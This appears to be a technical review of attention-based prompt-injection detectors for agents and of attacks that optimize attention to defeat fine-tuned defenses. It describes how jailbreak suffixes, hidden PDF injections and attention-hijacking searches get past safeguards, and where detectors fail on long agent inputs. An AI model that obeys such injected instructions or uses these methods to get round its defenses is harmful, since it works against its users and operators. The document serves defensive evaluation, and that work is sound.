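Attention Tracker needs no extra call to a language model, because the model already computes the attention weights when it processes the prompt. Kawasaki and Lee measured a delay of only a few milliseconds. But the operator needs white-box access and must know which tokens are the instruction and which are the data. Hung and colleagues point out that users of a closed model could still use the method if the model's developer released the focus score.

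If the protected model is closed, an operator could run a small open model in front of it as a separate detector. This would add a model call, and the score would describe the small model's attention, not the protected model's. The detector would be better suited to spotting commands in the data than to predicting whether the protected model will obey them.

Memory is the larger problem. Kawasaki and Lee report that storing the attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB, but they don't name the model. The increase of 7.9 GB fits a model like Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads. At 2,048 tokens, a full map holds about 4.2 million attention weights per head, so 1,024 heads need 8.0 GB at two bytes per weight (counting $2^{30}$ bytes to a gigabyte). The 336 heads of Qwen2 1.5B would need only 2.6 GB. The reported figures probably exclude the model's parameters, because 8 billion parameters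 at the same precision wouldn't fit in the 1.7 GB baseline.

The size of the attention maps grows with the square of the prompt's length, so at 8,192 tokens they would take 128 GB. A classifier that uses the model's internal vectors instead of its attention needed 2.2 GB at 2,048 tokens in Kawasaki and Lee's test.

Most systems avoid this cost in normal use by running a fast attention kernel such as FlashAttention, a program that computes a head's output without ever storing the full map. It can do so because the output is a ratio of two sums:

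$$o_n = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the scaled score of token $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector. The kernel processes the tokens in blocks, adding each block to running totals for the numerator and denominator and then discarding the block's scores. It rescales the totals to prevent overflow. The attention weight of token $i$ is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the final denominator, but the kernel has discarded $s_i$ by the time it finishes computing that denominator. Gupta and Tembey therefore had to run Attention Tracker with eager attention, the slower standard method, though the other detectors they tested could use fast kernels.

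A more efficient program could avoid the problem by computing only the last prompt token's attention weights, as Kawasaki and Lee suggest. The model already keeps every token's keys in memory to generate its answer, so the program could run the fast kernel as usual and then compare the last token's query with those keys. At 2,048 tokens, the resulting weights take about 4 MB for all 1,024 heads, or about 12 KB for just the three important heads in Llama 3.

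### What "training-free" means here

Hung and colleagues describe Attention Tracker as training-free, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged and doesn't require collecting real attacks. But as Kawasaki and Lee point out, it uses 60 labelled examples to select the heads, which is a simple form of training. The operator also has to choose $k$ and the threshold, and needs labelled attacks to measure how many a given threshold catches.

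The examples used to select the heads can also affect detection. Kawasaki and Lee reported an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3 on deepset using heads selected with synthetic sentences. Selecting the heads with deepset's own training examples instead raised it to 0.98, but changed the AUROC for the other four models by at most 0.01.

Avoiding conventional training may not save much work, because Qin and colleagues' presence classifier had an AUROC of about 1.0 on their sentiment task after training on only 100 examples. Attention Tracker's practical advantage is that its 60 examples can be synthetic, so an operator can select the heads before the application receives any inputs.

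## Checking the detector on agents, long inputs and harmless instructions

Selecting heads on synthetic sentences works only if the same heads also reveal attacks in the application's real inputs. Hung and colleagues showed that they do on short prompts. Agents are a harder case, because an agent reads long tool outputs such as bank records or chat logs, and an injection may be one line among many. In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee published what they describe as the first evaluation of Attention Tracker on realistic agent tasks. They used the five models from the original work and four datasets:

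- deepset, the collection of short prompts from the original tests;
- LLMail-Inject, 272 emails that contestants wrote to attack a simulated email assistant, each with a clean version;
- InjecAgent, which places injections in the output of a single tool, with 992 attacked outputs and 16 clean ones;
- AgentDojo, in which an agent works through a task in several steps, represented by 51 samples from its banking and Slack (workplace chat) tasks.

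On AgentDojo, the detector scored the prompt at the step where the agent reads the injected text. The prompt contained only the user's request and the tool's output, with no system prompt, so it was simpler than what most deployed agents process.

The table below gives the AUROC of Attention Tracker with heads selected on synthetic sentences.

| Dataset | Average of five models | Range |
|---|---|---|
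| deepset | 0.97 | 0.92–0.99 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.82–0.93 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.63–0.76 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.39–0.83 |

The average on AgentDojo is close to chance. Qwen2's AUROC of 0.39 means that clean tool outputs usually had lower focus scores than attacked ones, the reverse of what the detector assumes. Gemma 2 did best, at 0.83, but fell to 0.53 when Kawasaki and Lee selected its heads with examples from AgentDojo. Better-matched examples shouldn't make a detector so much worse, so the figures for single models are probably very noisy.

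### Why the focus score fails on agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee plotted Llama 3's focus scores against the length of the input. On deepset, clean prompts had clearly higher scores than attacked ones. AgentDojo's inputs were much longer, and the scores of the two groups largely overlapped there, so no threshold could separate them well.

Dilution by the long tool outputs could plausibly explain the failure, but Kawasaki and Lee didn't vary length on its own. AgentDojo's inputs also have more structure than deepset's, and the injections are embedded in realistic data. Padding short prompts with harmless tool output, or trimming long prompts around the injection, would show how much length contributes to the failure.

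Another problem is that the selection rule excludes heads whose attention to the instruction rises under attack. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of Qwen2's heads gave the user's request a larger share of attention when the tool output contained an injection. Selecting heads on AgentDojo's own examples therefore only raised the average AUROC over the five models from 0.57 to 0.62.

Some of those heads may not respond to attacks. In a small sample, a head that doesn't react to injections will still show a slight rise or fall by chance. When Kawasaki and Lee repeatedly resampled the AgentDojo training examples, 25.6% of the heads kept the same direction in no more than 75% of the resamples, so they don't interpret individual heads.

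### Weighing every head

Kawasaki and Lee replaced the focus score with a classifier called AttnDA, which uses all the heads. It is a version of Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from 1936 that looks for the weighted sum that best separates two groups. Each head gets a weight based on its share of attention to the instruction in clean and attacked training examples:

$$w_{l,h} = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}^{l,h} - \mu_{\text{clean}}^{l,h}}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[(\sigma_{\text{clean}}^{l,h})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{attack}}^{l,h})^2\right] + \varepsilon}$$

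Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the share in each group, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that prevents huge weights when a head hardly varies. The score of a new input is the weighted sum of its shares:

$$g = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\,\text{Share}^{l,h}$$

A high score suggests an attack. The table below gives a worked example with three invented heads and $\varepsilon = 0$. Heads A and B have the same values as in the example of Attention Tracker's selection rule, and head E's share rises under attack.

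| | Head A | Head B | Head E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mean (standard deviation) | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.05) |
| Attack mean (standard deviation) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.40 (0.05) |
| Attention Tracker | Uses it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| AttnDA weight | −160 | −40 | +20 |
| Gap in score between an average attack and an average clean input | 64 | 8 | 2 |

Head A still provides most of the evidence, but B and E now add some. Across hundreds of heads, such small contributions can add up to more than those of the few heads that Attention Tracker selects.

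The next table compares the two methods, again by average AUROC over the five models. "Own examples" means the training examples came from the same dataset as the test.

| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic examples | AttnDA, synthetic examples | Attention Tracker, own examples | AttnDA, own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
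| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA shows a large gain on AgentDojo only when it is trained on AgentDojo. When it is trained on synthetic examples, its average on AgentDojo is 0.62, which would be useless in practice, and it does worse than the simpler method on deepset and LLMail-Inject. An agent's attention weights contain a usable signal, but a detector has to learn it from examples of that agent's work.

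Training on one dataset and testing on another gives a similar result. Over the 12 possible pairs, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75, but AttnDA scored only 0.62 to 0.65 when tested on AgentDojo. An ordinary classifier trained on the model's last-layer vectors did worse, averaging 0.58 over the same pairs, although it did well on three of the four datasets when trained and tested on the same one. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that those vectors contain more detail about particular words, which makes it easier for a classifier to overfit.

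The learned weights show why transfer to AgentDojo fails. For Qwen2, Kawasaki and Lee compared the weights from each pair of datasets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the AgentDojo weights and those from the other datasets was only 0.06 to 0.17. Two sets of weights from resampled AgentDojo data had a similarity of 0.80, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Heads whose share rises under attack made up 27.1% of the total squared weight on AgentDojo, but at most 3.6% on any other dataset.

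AttnDA ignores correlations between heads, which Fisher's full method takes into account. The full method needs an estimate for every pair of heads, and Qwen2 has 336 heads, or more than 56,000 pairs. When trained on AgentDojo with Qwen2, the full method had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo but only 0.41 on InjecAgent, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for AttnDA. With so few training examples, most of the estimated correlations were probably specific to the sample.

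The small samples limit all of these results. The 51 AgentDojo samples supplied both the training and the test data. The 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, which excludes Attention Tracker's 0.62. That interval reflects only the choice of test samples, so the real uncertainty is larger. For AttnDA models trained on AgentDojo and tested on the other datasets, the intervals include Attention Tracker's averages. InjecAgent has the opposite imbalance, with only 16 clean outputs. Even if all 16 were in the test set, misranking one could change the AUROC by 0.06.

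The five models are also all small, and HiddenLayer, the AI security company with which Kawasaki is affiliated, sponsored the research.

### Harmless text that contains instructions

Legitimate tool outputs often tell the model to do something. A grammar tool may advise a writing assistant to use the active voice, and a shopping site may tell customers to apply a coupon at checkout. A detector that reacts to any command will flag both. In February 2026, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, proposed sorting untrusted text into three classes:

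- misaligned, if it contains an instruction that tries to override the intended task;
- aligned, if it contains an instruction that is consistent with that task;
- non-instruction, if it neither supports nor contradicts the task.

They define the intended task by a higher-priority instruction. For a tool's output this is the user's request, and for a user's message it is the system prompt.

Their detector, AlignSentinel, doesn't measure attention from the last prompt token. It reads how much each token of the untrusted text attends to each token of the higher-priority instruction, in every head. If the text has $|x|$ tokens and the instruction has $|s|$, this gives $|x| \cdot |s|$ pairs of tokens. Each pair has a list of attention weights $z_{i,j}$ with one entry per head. A small neural network then classifies the text in one of two ways. The simpler version averages the lists over all pairs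 before it classifies the result. The other first passes each list through an encoder $f$, a small network that the researchers train with the classifier, and then averages the outputs:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|s|} f(z_{i,j})$$

The order matters because averaging the weights before encoding them can hide a few strong connections. Suppose that in one text, a head gives one of 100 pairs a weight of 0.5 and the rest 0. In another text, it gives all 100 pairs a weight of 0.005. Both average 0.005. If the encoder outputs only the amount by which a weight exceeds 0.1, encoding each weight before averaging gives 0.004 for the first text and 0 for the second.

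This requires extracting more data. For a request of 50 tokens and a tool output of 2,000 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads produces about 100 million attention weights. At two bytes each, they take up 0.2 GB, compared with about 4 MB for the last token alone.

Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benchmark covering 80 agents in eight domains, such as coding and shopping. In one direct case, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops. The misaligned user message allows them, while the aligned message asks for code without them. In the indirect cases, the instruction is in a tool's output. For each domain, the researchers trained a detector on eight agents and tested it on the other two.

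The table below shows the error rates on Qwen3-8B as ranges over the eight domains. Aligned and non-instruction texts both count as clean.

| Detector | Direct: attacks missed | Direct: false alarms | Indirect: attacks missed | Indirect: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 49–95% | 0–2% | 1–49% | 1–15% |
| Prompt-Guard 2 | 95–100% | 0–1% | 70–100% | 0% |
| AlignSentinel (encoder first) | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |

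This is also an independent test of Attention Tracker, though by researchers promoting a competing method. Its poor result on direct attacks has at least two possible causes. There, even the clean messages are requests, and the attacks contradict only one constraint, so clean messages and attacks may draw similar amounts of attention from the system prompt. The threshold may also have been too low, since the detector raised almost no false alarms but missed most attacks. An AUROC would distinguish between these explanations, but Jia and colleagues don't report one.

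The false alarm rates also combine harmless instructions, which make up half of the clean tool outputs, with other clean text. If all of Attention Tracker's false alarms in the worst domain were on harmless instructions, it flagged 30% of those instructions.

AlignSentinel's detector would probably do worse on other data than in the paper's own tests. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test cases, so the detector may partly recognise how GPT-4o phrases malicious instructions. In the indirect cases, the detector could also rely on the topic. For example, a search for Nike coupons returns a misaligned output that proposes to role-play a resale scam, which has little to do with the user's request. Topic alone can't explain the direct results, because the aligned and misaligned messages there concern the same constraint, but differences in wording might explain them.

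Tests on other benchmarks are more informative. Jia and colleagues trained detectors on all eight domains and applied them to IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. On IHEval's rule-following tasks, the encoder-first version missed 4% to 10% of conflicts on three models and raised false alarms on 0% to 6% of aligned inputs. On 100 examples from Open-Prompt-Injection, it missed at most 5% of attacks, with false alarm rates of up to 6%. These error rates are low but well above those on the original benchmark. None of the tests used AgentDojo.

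Using three classes instead of two improves detection only slightly. When Jia and colleagues trained the simpler version to separate only misaligned text from everything else, it missed at most 3% of indirect attacks and raised false alarms in at most 4% of clean cases. With three classes, both figures were at most 1%. Most of the advantage over Attention Tracker must therefore come from richer attention data and from training on harmless instructions, which teaches the classifier that a command alone is not an attack.

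### Injections that the model would ignore

Rejecting an injection that the model would have ignored costs the user an answer for no gain in security, which is why BASIS, the system from Qin and colleagues, uses two classifiers. From the heads' attention shares, one estimates the probability $p_{\text{exist}}$ that the data contains an injection, and the other estimates the probability $p_{\text{breach}}$ that the model would follow it. BASIS refuses the input only if

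$$p_{\text{exist}} > \tau_p \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{breach}} > \tau_b$$

The operator sets the thresholds $\tau_p$ and $\tau_b$. Each probability comes from a logistic regression, which adds the weighted shares and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. During training, a penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero and keeps the rest stable when several heads carry the same information.

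The first classifier is trained on clean and attacked inputs. The second is trained only on attacks, so it can't succeed just by telling attacks from clean text. Qin and colleagues labelled those attacks by applying a fixed rule for each task to the model's answers. In use, BASIS doesn't need the model's answer, because both probabilities are available before the model starts to write.

The table below gives their results for sentiment classification on Qwen3-8B, with 500 attacks for each version of the developer's instruction, from the basic one (0) to the strongest (5). The counts of refused and missed attacks are calculated from the reported percentages.

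| Version | Attacks the model resisted | Of these, refused by BASIS | Attacks the model followed | Of these, missed by BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 322 | 40 (12.4%) | 178 | 8 (4%) |
| 1 | 235 | 21 (8.9%) | 265 | 19 (7%) |
| 2 | 457 | 42 (9.2%) | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| 3 | 450 | 28 (6.2%) | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| 4 | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 0 | – |
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 0 | – |

Attention Tracker refused every attack the model resisted and missed none of the successful ones. BASIS recovers most of the answers that Attention Tracker loses, but it lets a few successful attacks through.

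For version 2, BASIS missed about a fifth of the 43 attacks that worked without a defense. Qin and colleagues' summary gives only 1.8% because it divides the missed attacks by all 500 attempts, most of which would have failed anyway. This makes the trade-off look better in their summary than in the last column.

Results also vary by task. Averaged over six models, BASIS refused 9.3% of resisted attacks in sentiment classification but 30.7% in translation. Translation may be harder because the model has to reproduce the content of the data, including any commands in it. BASIS caught 91% to 95% of successful attacks, depending on the task.

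Splitting the decision between two classifiers makes little difference. A single classifier trained to separate successful attacks from everything else refused 18.7% of the attacks the model resisted, on average, compared with 18.4% for the pair. The choice of attention measure hardly matters either, once a classifier can weight the attention heads. On reading comprehension with Qwen3-8B, the raw attention to the instruction, the raw attention to the data and the instruction's share of attention each predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of about 0.95.

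Qin and colleagues also use the second classifier to rate the developer's instruction before deployment. They average its predicted probability over a set of attacks and subtract the result from 1. Over 144 combinations of model, task and instruction, this rating had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual success rate of attacks. The rating is of limited use, because an operator must already run the model on many attacks to train the classifier, and those runs give the success rate directly.

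Each of the four tasks ended after one answer. In an agent, an injection that BASIS lets through stays in the context, and the model may follow it at a later step. A version for agents would have to repeat the prediction at each step or remove the injected text once the first classifier has found it.

### Long contexts and documents

Long inputs also cause trouble for detectors that don't use attention. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that existing detectors weaken as the context grows. They also criticise Attention Tracker for assuming that an injection must divert attention from the original task. Their main comparisons don't include Attention Tracker, so they don't test this criticism.

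Their results do show how poorly some other detectors worked on long text. Without a defense, Qwen3-4B followed 86% of directly worded injections on GovReport, a dataset for summarizing long reports. PromptGuard left that figure unchanged, and PIGuard, another trained text classifier, reduced it only to 80%. DataSentinel, a fine-tuned form of known-answer detection, reduced it to 12% but also lowered the model's summarization score on clean reports from 0.31 to 0.07. The test didn't include a short version of the same reports, so these figures can't show how much length contributed.

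Wang and colleagues instead use attention to choose the text that a second language model should inspect. When the agent proposes an action, their system, AgentWatcher, averages the attention from the action's tokens to each token of the context, over all heads. It picks the three ten-token windows with the highest averages and adds the 150 tokens before each and the 50 after. The second model reads these passages, at most 630 tokens in total, and applies written rules about what counts as an injection. A separate open model can supply the attention weights, so the method also works for closed agents.

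AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate to 6% on GovReport and from 22% to 1% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 73% to 71%. Most of this protection comes from the second model. When Wang and colleagues gave it the whole context instead of the selected passages, the attack success rates were again 6% and 1%. Selection helped more on a code dataset, where it lowered the rate from 10% to 3%. Each check takes about 8 seconds, so they recommend running it only before risky actions.

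An attacker can also hide an injection from a PDF's human reader by printing it in white or placing it outside the visible page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a benchmark of 29,322 such files and harmless counterparts. They discuss Attention Tracker but don't test it. Like any detector that works on a model's input, it would receive the text after extraction, which may remove the evidence that a sentence was hidden. PromptGuard, which they tested on extracted text, found only 25% of the injected files.

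### How many alarms are real

In the earlier example of 10,000 emails, 9 correct alarms came with about 100 false ones. More generally, if a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and the detector catches a fraction $t$ of attacks and flags a fraction $f$ of clean inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one in 1,000 of the emails contains an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless emails, then 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%, of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would raise this only to 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

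It takes a large test to show that a detector is this accurate. If the detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean inputs, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 0.09% therefore takes about 3,300 clean inputs with no false alarms, far more clean inputs than Kawasaki and Lee's agent datasets contain.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, which may need a check after every tool call. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt about 18% of clean tasks with 20 tool calls.

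### What a validation must include

A high score can come from a flaw in the test data. In Thienpreecha and Subramanian's tests, a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated injected PDFs from harmless ones perfectly. They checked which words it relied on and found markers that their own generator had added to the injected files. Their preferred detector didn't use the markers and reached an AUROC of 0.998.

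They used several other checks that would suit a detector based on attention:

- They kept all versions of a document on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the detector couldn't succeed by recognising the document.
- They paired injected files with harmless variants of the same document. Their detector gave the injected file the higher score in all 973 test pairs.
- They shuffled the labels and trained again. The AUROC fell to 0.507, as it should when there is nothing to learn.
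- They left whole families of attack out of the training data. On instructions hidden as acrostics, the detector ranked the injected file above its harmless partner only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Even after these checks, an operator can infer little from the AUROC about how many alarms would be real. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. If one file in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 2% of the detector's alarms would be real.

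The operator should test an attention-based detector on full-length inputs from the application itself, taken from both the first and later steps of an agent's work. The test should include clean inputs that contain legitimate instructions, with the false alarm rate on these measured separately. Some clean inputs should also be as long as the attacked ones, so that the detector can't score well just by picking up the dilution of attention in longer inputs. Detection rates can differ widely between successful and failed attacks, so the operator should record whether the model followed each injection. The operator must fix the heads, weights and threshold before the final test, and repeat the whole procedure when the model changes.

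## Judging robustness against attacks that optimize attention

Developers usually judge a model's robustness by running known attacks and counting how many succeed. A low count can mean the model is robust or that the attacks are weak. For adversarial suffixes, the usual attack is GCG, which selects text only by how likely it makes the attacker's desired output. Since 2024, researchers have built attacks that also favor text that draws the model's attention to the attacker's words.

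Comparing an attack that optimizes attention with plain GCG tests the defense and also gives evidence on whether drawing attention helps attacks succeed. If it does, a search that optimizes attention should find better attacks than plain GCG.

### Success on the original request

In *AttnGCG*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) compared the two searches on seven open models from 2023 and 2024. They gave both searches the same 100 harmful requests and the same number of steps, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. They also optimized a single suffix per model on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. The table below gives the attack success rates, with the search that rewards attention labeled "attention".

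| Model | Same request, GCG | Same request, attention | Unseen requests, GCG | Unseen requests, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47% | 51% | 81% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| Gemma 2B | 73% | 81% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma 7B | 63% | 75% | 85% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83% | 89% | 85% | 98% |
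| Average | 64.3% | 70.6% | 80.3% | 91.7% |

On the original requests, the gain ranges from 1 to 12 percentage points. A success rate near 50% on 100 requests has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gains of 3 and 4 points on two of the Llama models could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain a gain on all seven models. Mistral had little room to improve because plain GCG already succeeded on 94% of requests.

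The results suggest that the extra reward for attention produced more answers that met the request, rather than more answers in which the model agreed and then rambled. When Wang and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, the average success rate rose only from 74.1% to 78.0%, less than it did under GPT-4's stricter judgment. On the two Gemma models, the gap between the two measures shrank from 23.5 points to 15.5.

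Keeping the reward for the wanted output probably matters in these attacks. Wang and colleagues found that the average attention per token of the request fell from 0.058 at the start of the search to 0.046 with GCG and 0.042 with the attention-based version. GCG produced about three quarters of that fall without any reward for attention. AutoDAN's templates lowered the average to 0.012, but they succeeded on 35% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 58% for the attention-based suffixes. Wang and colleagues explain that a model may give irrelevant answers when its attention to the request is too low.

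### Transfer to other requests and models

The gains are larger on unseen requests, where the average success rate rose by 11.4 points and Llama 3 8B's rose by 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that a suffix which captures attention by itself depends less on the wording of any one request. But each figure in the last two columns comes from a single suffix, so a lucky or unlucky search could account for much of the difference on any one model.

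Ben-Tov and colleagues provide better evidence in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* because they ran many searches. They had found that suffixes that hijack attention more strongly work on more requests, so in June 2025 they added a reward for attention to the suffix. For each model, they used ten requests and three repeats, optimizing each suffix on a single request. They then measured the share of other harmful requests on which each suffix worked.

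| Model | GCG | With the attention reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% ± 2.1 | 20.9% ± 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 9.5% ± 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% ± 3.1 | 38.6% ± 2.8 | 1.1 |

The error ranges are far apart for Gemma and Llama but overlap for Qwen, so the gain on Qwen may not be real. This is surprising, because the correlation between hijacking and generality was at least as strong on Qwen as on Gemma. Ordinary GCG may already find suffixes that capture most of the useful attention on Qwen, leaving little to gain. A strong correlation on a model did not predict how much an attacker would gain by exploiting that correlation.

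The reward required no extra compute, which affects what an evaluator should count as a low-compute attack. The standard way to get a general suffix is to optimize it on many requests at once, and optimizing one shared suffix on ten requests takes as much compute as ten separate searches. With the same total compute, at least one of the ten attention-based suffixes beat the shared suffix in two of three repeats on Gemma and in all three on Llama and Qwen. With plain GCG, this happened in none of the repeats on Gemma, two on Llama and three on Qwen. However, these results compare the best of ten suffixes with a single one. On Gemma, only 6% of the attention-based suffixes beat the shared one, so an attacker would still have to find out which suffixes were good.

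Attack success rates rose much less on closed models. Wang and colleagues optimized suffixes on Llama 2 7B and Mixtral and tested them on four versions of GPT-3.5, one version of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The average success rate rose from 42.7% to 45.5%. Most of that average comes from the GPT-3.5 versions, on which the rate rose from 61% to 65%. On GPT-4 and Gemini Pro together, it rose from 6% to 7%.

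The average also leaves out the newest models they tested. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, GCG succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and the attention-based version in 1%, but Wang and colleagues say these rates are too low to support a conclusion. All of these closed models are now old. The results give no reason to expect that rewarding attention while optimizing an attack on one model makes the attack much more dangerous to a current closed model.

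### Models fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions

Plain GCG already worked fairly often in the jailbreak tests. A defense that GCG can hardly break is a harder test of whether optimizing attention adds anything, and two defenses against prompt injection seemed to be that strong.

*StruQ* (2024) puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input and marks the boundary with reserved tokens. It trains the model on examples where the data contains a stray instruction and the correct answer doesn't follow it. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argued that this teaches the model what to say but not what to avoid. Its method therefore shows the model two answers to each injected prompt. In one example, the developer asks for a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers but then asks whether dinosaurs existed. The training makes the function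 more likely and an answer about dinosaurs less likely.

Both methods reward the right answer but set no target for attention. A model could therefore learn to answer the training examples correctly while remaining vulnerable to text that redirects its attention more strongly.

Chen and colleagues reported that SecAlign stopped every handwritten attack they tried and kept the success rate of optimized attacks mostly below 10%. In their tests, GCG almost never succeeded against SecAlign but still broke StruQ in more than half of attempts.

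In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) then attacked both defenses with a search that rewards attention to the injected instruction. They used defended models from the original researchers and 40 examples from those researchers' test set, in which the attacker wants the model to print one fixed word. The table below shows their results against SecAlign. The first column gives how much optimized text the attacker could add, relative to the original tests.

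| Optimized text | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, attention | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25% longer | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% longer | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 75% longer | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Pandya and colleagues' main attack success rates are 75% for Mistral and 57.5% for Llama 3, but these come from different lengths. At the defenders' length, the attention-based attack broke 30 of the 40 Mistral examples, compared with 13 for GCG, but only 8 of the 40 Llama examples, compared with 5 for GCG. With so few examples, the 95% interval is about 60% to 86% for the main Mistral figure and 42% to 71% for the main Llama figure.

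The advantage of targeting attention over using GCG also changes with the length of the attacker's text. As the text gets longer, the lead shrinks from 42.5 points to 12.5 on Mistral, because GCG catches up, but grows from 7.5 points to 27.5 on Llama 3. An evaluator therefore can't estimate what a better attack would achieve by running GCG alone and multiplying the result by a fixed factor.

Attention explains only part of SecAlign's apparent failure. Even at the length the defenders used, GCG had a much higher success rate in Pandya and colleagues' runs than the near-zero rate the defenders had reported. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also found that plain GCG was more successful when varied injected tasks replaced the single fixed word. On a scale where 1 means complete success, GCG averaged 0.24 against SecAlign's Llama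 3 on one benchmark (50 cases) and 0.72 on another (25 cases). The effect of targeting attention should therefore be measured by comparing the two attacks within the same experiment, such as 75% against 32.5%, rather than by comparing with the defenders' figure.

Pandya and colleagues first ran GCG against StruQ and broke 28 of 40 examples on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama 3. They then ran the attention-based attack on the remaining examples and broke 10 of 12 on Mistral and 8 of 17 on Llama 3. This shows that surviving GCG did not make an example safe, but it is weaker evidence that targeting attention made the difference. A second GCG run from a different starting text might also have broken some of these examples, since Pandya and colleagues found that the starting text can decide whether an attack succeeds.

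The comparison with GCG on SecAlign uses the same starting text and number of steps for both attacks, but the attention-based search took about twice as long on the hardware used. The comparison also omits 10 of the 50 chosen examples for lack of resources. If those were the longest prompts, the results may not apply well to long inputs.

### The attacker's knowledge and the defenders' later work

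Pandya and colleagues assume an attacker with full white-box access who also knows the entire prompt, including the user's instruction, which they say is often unrealistic. Chen and colleagues made the same assumption when they tested SecAlign, and also said that real attackers typically lack such access. Pandya and colleagues' results therefore contradict the defenders' claims under the defenders' own assumptions about the attacker, but they don't show how often an attacker would succeed against a deployed product.

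An attacker can meet one part of the assumption more easily than the other. Anyone can obtain the weights of a defended model once its developers publish them, but someone who plants an instruction on a web page rarely knows what the next user will ask. The attack also targeted one fixed output, and Pandya and colleagues leave open whether it would work when the output has to vary, for example when the attacker wants private details from a conversation.

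Some of the defenders have since built a successor to their defense. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that the original training had taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the simulated injections came at the end of the data. In an agent, the last instruction can be the user's own request. A Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned with injections only at the end completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 84.5% when about half of the training injections were placed at the beginning.

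The successor covers newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B, and its developers report better overall security than SecAlign against fixed attacks and against GCG attacks adapted to the defense. On Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered the success rate of injections from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. The developers describe it as a first step, not a solution. The GCG results don't establish how the newer models would fare against attacks that optimize attention, since the original SecAlign also looked strong against GCG.

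### Attention as evidence of a cause

An attack can also shift attention without being optimized to do so. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) measured attention in SecAlign's version of Llama 3 8B as they gave it suffixes from successive stages of a search that rewarded only the output the attacker wanted. As the attack grew stronger, attention in the important heads moved from the user's prompt to the injected text, slightly at first, then rapidly, and then leveled off.

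Fine-tuning had therefore not removed the distraction effect from this model. The suffixes changed in content but not length, so dilution can't explain the shift. But Yang and colleagues averaged only over attacks that eventually succeeded, and they had chosen the heads for their response to injections. Their result can't show whether failed attacks would have moved attention just as far.

Taken with the attack results, this means that optimizing an attack for the wanted output shifts attention, and optimizing it for attention often makes that output more likely. This is better evidence that attention plays a causal role than a correlation across finished attacks, because the researchers changed the goal of the search and success changed with it. It is still weaker evidence than editing the attention weights directly, because text that looks more like a command might draw attention and separately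 make the model more likely to obey. Optimizing for attention would then find such text even if attention had no effect on the output.

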